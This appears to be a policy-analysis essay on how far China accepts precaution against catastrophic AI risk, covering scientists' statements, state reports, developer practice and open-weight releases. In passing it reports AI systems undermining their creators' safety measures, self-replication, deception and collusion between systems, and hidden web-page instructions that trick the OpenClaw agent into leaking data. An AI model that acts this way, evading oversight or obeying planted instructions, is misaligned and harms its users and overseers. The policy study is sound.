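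The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), treats safety as something that benefits every country, whoever pays for it. The main mechanism, described in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), would require developers to present a "high-confidence safety case" before deploying a model whose capabilities exceed a set threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release. National safety authorities would also agree on incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs chosen in advance that trigger a response.

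*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, applies the burden of proving safety to systems that companies "develop or deploy", so it also covers work inside the laboratory. The Venice signatories also called for research into ways for states to check one another's safety claims. Such checks would weaken Beijing's objection to a slowdown.

At the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the signatories stated that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They had previously treated the danger as mainly a future one. They called for mandatory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after deployment, and AI that is safe by design. They also asked for red lines on AI behaviour that an international body could help verify. Behaviour is easier to check than ability, but a rule limited to behaviour would allow a model that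 could copy itself as long as it had not done so.

Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai, as did two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that Yu Xiaohui heads. That November, CAICT published the report that rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Its staff could hold both views without contradiction if they thought the danger was severe but distant, though the report is the better guide to what CAICT plans to do first.

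The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, focused on misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories, again including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, expected groups with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked states to recognise the shared threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on frontier models and improve testing. These requests are closer to what the Chinese government already wants, and Tsinghua's summary does not mention proof of safety before release.

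| Demand | Dialogue | Degree of precaution | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a common threat from AI-enabled attacks | London | Naming the risk | States |
| Register powerful models and training runs | Beijing, Venice | Monitoring | Developers report to governments |
| Report incidents and set tripwires | Venice | Monitoring | Developers and national safety authorities |
| Pass safety evaluations or present a safety case before deployment | Venice, Shanghai | Evidence before release | Developers carry the burden of proof |
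| Show that systems in development will not cross a red line | Beijing, Venice | Limiting development | Developers carry the burden of proof |
| Close global markets to countries with weaker rules | Beijing | Limiting development and release | States, after an international audit |

### How representative the signatories are

IDAIS brings together people already willing to discuss extreme risks, so its signature lists cannot show what share of Chinese AI researchers agree. Many of the best-known signatories are from Tsinghua, and nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four statements. Singer and colleagues describe the group's outlook as a minority position in Chinese AI policy, where most attention goes to development. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many in the wider public find warnings of an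 AI apocalypse remote and distinctly Western.

Some signatories ask for less individually than in their joint statements. In March 2024 Zhang Hongjiang called for every future AI model to pass a safety certification and mentioned possible human extinction. But he proposed spending 10 or 15 percent of research budgets on safety, well below the one-third in the statements he had signed. Xue Lan compared global rules on loss of control to those for civil aviation. Concordia AI reported that both men also supported open-source AI, which conflicts with the demand in the Beijing statement that governments be able to stop the distribution of dangerous models.

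Huang Tiejun's position has changed more. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was arguing that researchers should speed up work on defences rather than slow AI down. He expects AGI around 2045, which would leave time to build those defences. But BAAI, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research.

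Gao Wen also thinks there is time. At the World AI Conference in July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. This is compatible with Gao's 2021 paper, which argued that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic, not that it was close. Zhou advocates a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate. An official from the state planning commission has praised it, perhaps because it sounds like the government's balance between development and safety. Taken literally, though, it would require pausing capability work whenever safety fell behind.

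Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, worries more about the present. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary, and pointed to fraud using deepfakes. At the time he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons. He believes that truly intelligent machines need some freedom from human control, but he also wants restrictions on any that surpass humans. To prevent accidents, he recommends rigorous evaluation and supervision from research to use, which would cover more of the research stage than the 2023 Measures do. He is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

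These scientists disagree mainly about timing and about whether to respond to the danger with limits or with better defences. None of them says that advanced AI would be safe if left alone. The essay on Huang, Zhou and Zhang concedes that some experts may talk about safety to be seen as among the world's farsighted scientists. But it gives reason to doubt that they are performing for foreigners, since most of the speeches it cites were given in Chinese to audiences in China.

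### Warnings close to the leadership

In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Three months later, at the World AI Conference, Zheng devoted a slide to safety and governance, according to Concordia AI. He said that AI was beginning to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that hasty deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

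Zheng, who had not spoken publicly about such risks before, was making the same argument Gao made in 2021. His speech is evidence only of his own view. The official summary is consistent with the Politburo having heard this argument too, but it does not mention self-improvement.

In November 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led an international report with about 40 contributors for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They discussed threats to human survival and proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive work on missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Their emergency protocols would let countries suspend risky experiments and halt a model's deployment after someone identified a catastrophic risk. Concordia AI found that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

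Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, similarly proposed that domestic law should let the State Council suspend, under strict conditions, the development or deployment of AI that threatens human existence. This power can stop development, as the fourth degree of precaution requires, but it puts the burden of proof back on the state. Officials would have to recognise the danger before they could act, whereas the Beijing and Venice statements would require the developer to show that there was none.

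### The China AI Safety and Development Association

After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, Chinese experts began discussing one of their own, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Several of the same people helped build it, and Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, reversing the English order.

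Fu Ying introduced it to foreign readers as China's counterpart to the other institutes. In the same article she disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source AI, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find even if it makes misuse easier. In July 2025 an official of the state planning commission confirmed that its members had founded it with government support.

The association represents China in talks with foreign institutes and advises the government. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Some of the Chinese association's members test models, but the association itself does not. It has imposed no safety requirements on Chinese developers.

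A text it presented in Paris borrows from the scientists' statements. It includes proposals to set early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks" and to enable the international community to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which is close to the wording of the Beijing statement. It omits the developer's burden of proof, the closing of markets and the one-third share for safety research, which leaves mostly monitoring.

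## How far China accepts precaution: the analysts' disagreement and the evidence

Chinese officials have warned about catastrophic risk in guidance and speeches, but their binding rules mostly deal with content. Analysts interpret this mismatch differently. Some believe Chinese leaders are increasingly worried about catastrophe. Others believe leaders have put the risk on their agenda but have not decided what to do about it. The most sceptical believe that when Chinese officials say "AI safety", they still mostly mean political control.

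### Three readings of the record

Those who argue that concern is real and rising point to who has named the danger, and how precisely. Professors raised it first, followed by the drafters of technical guidance and, by September 2026, the main AI regulator. A November 2025 white paper on arms control from China's State Council Information Office also called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI thinks this was the first document directly from the central government to highlight that danger.

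Concordia AI, which released the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July, promotes AI safety as well as studying it, so it has a reason to look for signs of progress. But it also publishes contrary evidence. For example, it noted that the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI, and that the chemical passage may have served to advertise a workshop China had co-hosted.

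Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment think policy is less settled. In August 2024, Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" that China shared the concern about extreme risks, but he found mixed signals in official commentaries on that summer's Third Plenum resolution. One explained AI safety in terms of jobs, privacy and international norms, while another, in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer found much more detail on catastrophic risk in TC260's second framework. They judged that the committee wrote it mainly for Chinese readers, because it came out during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, which makes it harder to dismiss as diplomacy. Still, they concluded that Beijing gave more weight to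 development than to risk, in both words and practice.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, suggest that policy might stay unsettled because Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and loosen it when they feel behind. Between 2020 and 2022, with the economy recovering and Chinese companies dominating the market for facial recognition, the state fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote its first rules on algorithms. Then ChatGPT appeared, growth fell to 3.1 percent, and American export controls threatened the supply of chips, so regulators softened the generative AI rules. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leaders' confidence, which favored tightening, but the economy stayed weak, which favored loosening. The two had not conflicted since 2017. If this account is right, officials might relax a rule against catastrophic risk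 the next time China fell behind. More confidence would not necessarily bring more precaution either, because the tightening in 2020 targeted content and companies.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, makes the sceptical case in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The group supports talks on catastrophic risk, but argues that the Party's pursuit of AI as a source of national strength limits what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It also argues that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For instance, a chatbot that reliably repeats the official account of Chinese history does well in a Chinese safety assessment, but readers elsewhere might call it a propaganda tool.

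The China Media Project also disputes a claim by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Its main example of "imagined convergence" is a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024.

### Whether official warnings bind anyone

No Chinese developer has to prove that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse or loss of control before releasing it. Sheehan and Singer liken the framework to the US standards institute's voluntary guidance on AI risk, but they expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster. There was a precedent for this, as TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry out the first framework four months after its release, and some of these were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after the second framework, the committee invited organisations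 to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

The standards that took effect, however, covered labels on AI-generated content, and such labels help people spot fakes but do not address weapons or loss of control. The pattern continued in 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, covered two official texts that year. The rules on AI companions bind companies, but the text on agents is a research report that proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report focuses on data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

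The authorities can react quickly when a product worries them. In March 2026, as the AI agent OpenClaw was spreading fast, they warned its users about familiar harms. China's cybersecurity emergency team said that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which warned that the agent could spread misinformation, as AI Safety in China reported.

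A shortage of suitable institutions may matter as much as a lack of will. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither China nor the United States has combined the technical ability to evaluate models with the authority to act on national security. In 2024, Sheehan suggested that a Chinese body comparable to the British and American safety institutes would be a strong sign of official intent. The association China set up the following year has no regulatory powers.

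The China Media Project describes the rules now in force most accurately. Sheehan and Singer could reply that Chinese regulators usually start with guidance, and Concordia could add that the guidance now covers agents and loss of control as well as content. Both replies are predictions about future rules.

### How state advisers rank loss of control

CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, helps set AI standards and runs safety tests. Its 58-page report of November 2025 sorts risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI summarised the results:

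| Risk | Possible harm | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risks already present in current systems (no examples given) | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |
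| Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Not specified | Not specified | Low for the early-stage uses | Low |

Under this method, a data leak ranks above the loss of human control, and an immature technology gets a lower priority while prevention is still possible. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The report's account of what Chinese testers look for also supports the sceptics. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed them.

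CAICT made the ranking a year ago, though, before the Hugging Face break-in and Xi's speech in Shanghai. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers November's *Qiushi* article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. CAICT has also kept testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a new round with voluntary registration for companies.

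Loss of control also competes for attention with unemployment, a more visible problem. Sheehan reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of AI-driven unemployment has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials.

All this fits the Carnegie view that catastrophic risk is on China's agenda but not near the top. Concordia's best reply is that later events have made this ranking out of date. In the China Media Project's view, a higher ranking would change little as long as the tests measured political compliance.

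### What developers test and what they hold back

Concordia runs its own tests through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform so that outsiders do not have to rely on what companies disclose. The platform gives each model separate risk indices for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and tracks the indices as new models come out.

Its early results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, showed that the highest risk index for any model rose within a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. Risk stayed low in all four areas for the American GPT and Claude models. The Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had early spikes in risk and then improved, including on cyberattacks.

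In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may explain some of the rise. The indices also measure how finished models behave, so they do not show whether a developer ran such tests before release.

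Chinese companies have a poor record of keeping their safety promises. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though compliance was patchy worldwide. DeepSeek, which had signed the December 2024 pledge, was not among the signatories of a slightly stronger version in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risks, but expert reviewers still found that companies' disclosures neglected key risks.

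Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed body, worked with Concordia on the most demanding Chinese scheme. It covers seven dangers, including self-replication, deception and collusion between AI systems, and sets two thresholds for each. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the "red line", the scheme calls for suspending development or deployment, the strongest degree of precaution, but does not oblige any company to do so. In the laboratory's tests, no recent model crossed a red line.

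Chinese developers became more careful in 2026. According to Concordia's newsletter, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and initially held back the weights, and by October Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks and ByteDance had set up a safety department. Delaying the release of weights lets a company watch how people misuse the hosted model and fix it, which becomes impossible once others have copies. But the delay only postpones the risk if the company releases the weights on a fixed date whatever it finds, and it amounts to a requirement for evidence only if a bad result can stop the release.

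Chinese companies are also pursuing self-improving AI, one of the abilities that worry scientists most. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Z.ai's chief executive signed the 2024 statement against AI that improves itself without human approval and help. A self-training model would not violate the statement if engineers approved each step, but it would leave them with less to do and less to check. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match human abilities but not to far exceed them, which would explain why self-improvement alarms them less.

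The staged release is good evidence for Concordia's view that concern is growing, because the 2023 Measures did not require Z.ai to wait. A sceptic would answer that a company can drop a voluntary precaution as soon as a competitor releases first.

### Open-weight models

A cautious regulator should worry more about open-weight models than about hosted chatbots, because nobody can recall them and others can remove their safeguards with further training. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that models without these safeguards make it easier for terrorists to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material.

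CAICT's own tests show that the danger is real. In 2025 it examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and, according to Concordia AI, rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced techniques to bypass their safeguards.

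Chinese companies have still continued to release stronger models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials found the risks tolerable when companies published the weights of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. China benefits greatly from open models, which have put its technology into workflows around the world while American companies keep even their older models closed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes open models among the ways China is working around its shortage of computing power.

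Some Chinese developers also see openness as protection against concentrated power. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else is left with weak systems. He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. His argument is serious, but the objection about pathogens still stands, because the few people who would use an open model to kill could download it too.

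In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen 2026) reported analysts' warnings that tighter regulation might be imminent as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), which could leave most models unrestricted and require tests or delays for the most capable. Concordia AI said the export controls that China proposed in October were "not the end of open weight".

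China's acceptance of open-weight releases is hard to reconcile with the view that it already takes a precautionary approach to catastrophic risk. It is also hard to reconcile with the sceptics' view that the state cares only about controlling information, because foreign users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its censorship, and such a state might have objected. But it may not mind, since the content rules still apply to any service for the mainland public. The record fits most easily with the Carnegie analysts' view that officials know about the danger, value the benefits and have not decided at what point to restrict releases.

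### Whether Chinese experts would accept a slowdown

American opponents of an AI slowdown often argue that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and that China will not. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) was struck by how many people in the AI industry relied on this argument after admitting they were not experts on China.

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) compare the ministries' hostile replies to Dario Amodei in September with China's reaction to earlier statements. They point out that in June and July other American executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not respond. Officials objected only after Amodei had combined the idea with tighter chip controls and criticism of the Chinese Communist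 Party, and they mostly attacked what he said about China. Their earlier silence suggests that the idea of slowing down did not provoke them, though it does not mean that they agreed with it.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technologists and policy experts expressed scepticism more often than outright rejection. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversations, some influential members of the policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in slowing development as one response. These people are unnamed, so readers cannot check their remarks, but advisers would have had good reason not to make them publicly after the ministries had spoken.

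Two weeks after that article appeared, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, publicly took the opposite position. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He opposed rules that would hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulation to concentrate on making AI trustworthy. His 2021 paper had warned that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would be catastrophic, so experts who accept the danger may still oppose a slowdown.

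Competition pushes people further down the hierarchy in the same way. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to surpass him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps building it because other companies would build it anyway, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American developers say much the same about China. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down at the September summit, and that Donald Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

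The evidence only narrowly supports Sheehan and Zhuang's distinction between scepticism and rejection, because the experts who favour slowing down are anonymous, while Gao is named. Concordia could point to the senior Chinese scientists who have publicly signed calls for limits. The China Media Project would reply that experts' opinions matter little compared with the Party's goals, and that advisers who want a slowdown must wait until the leadership wants one too.
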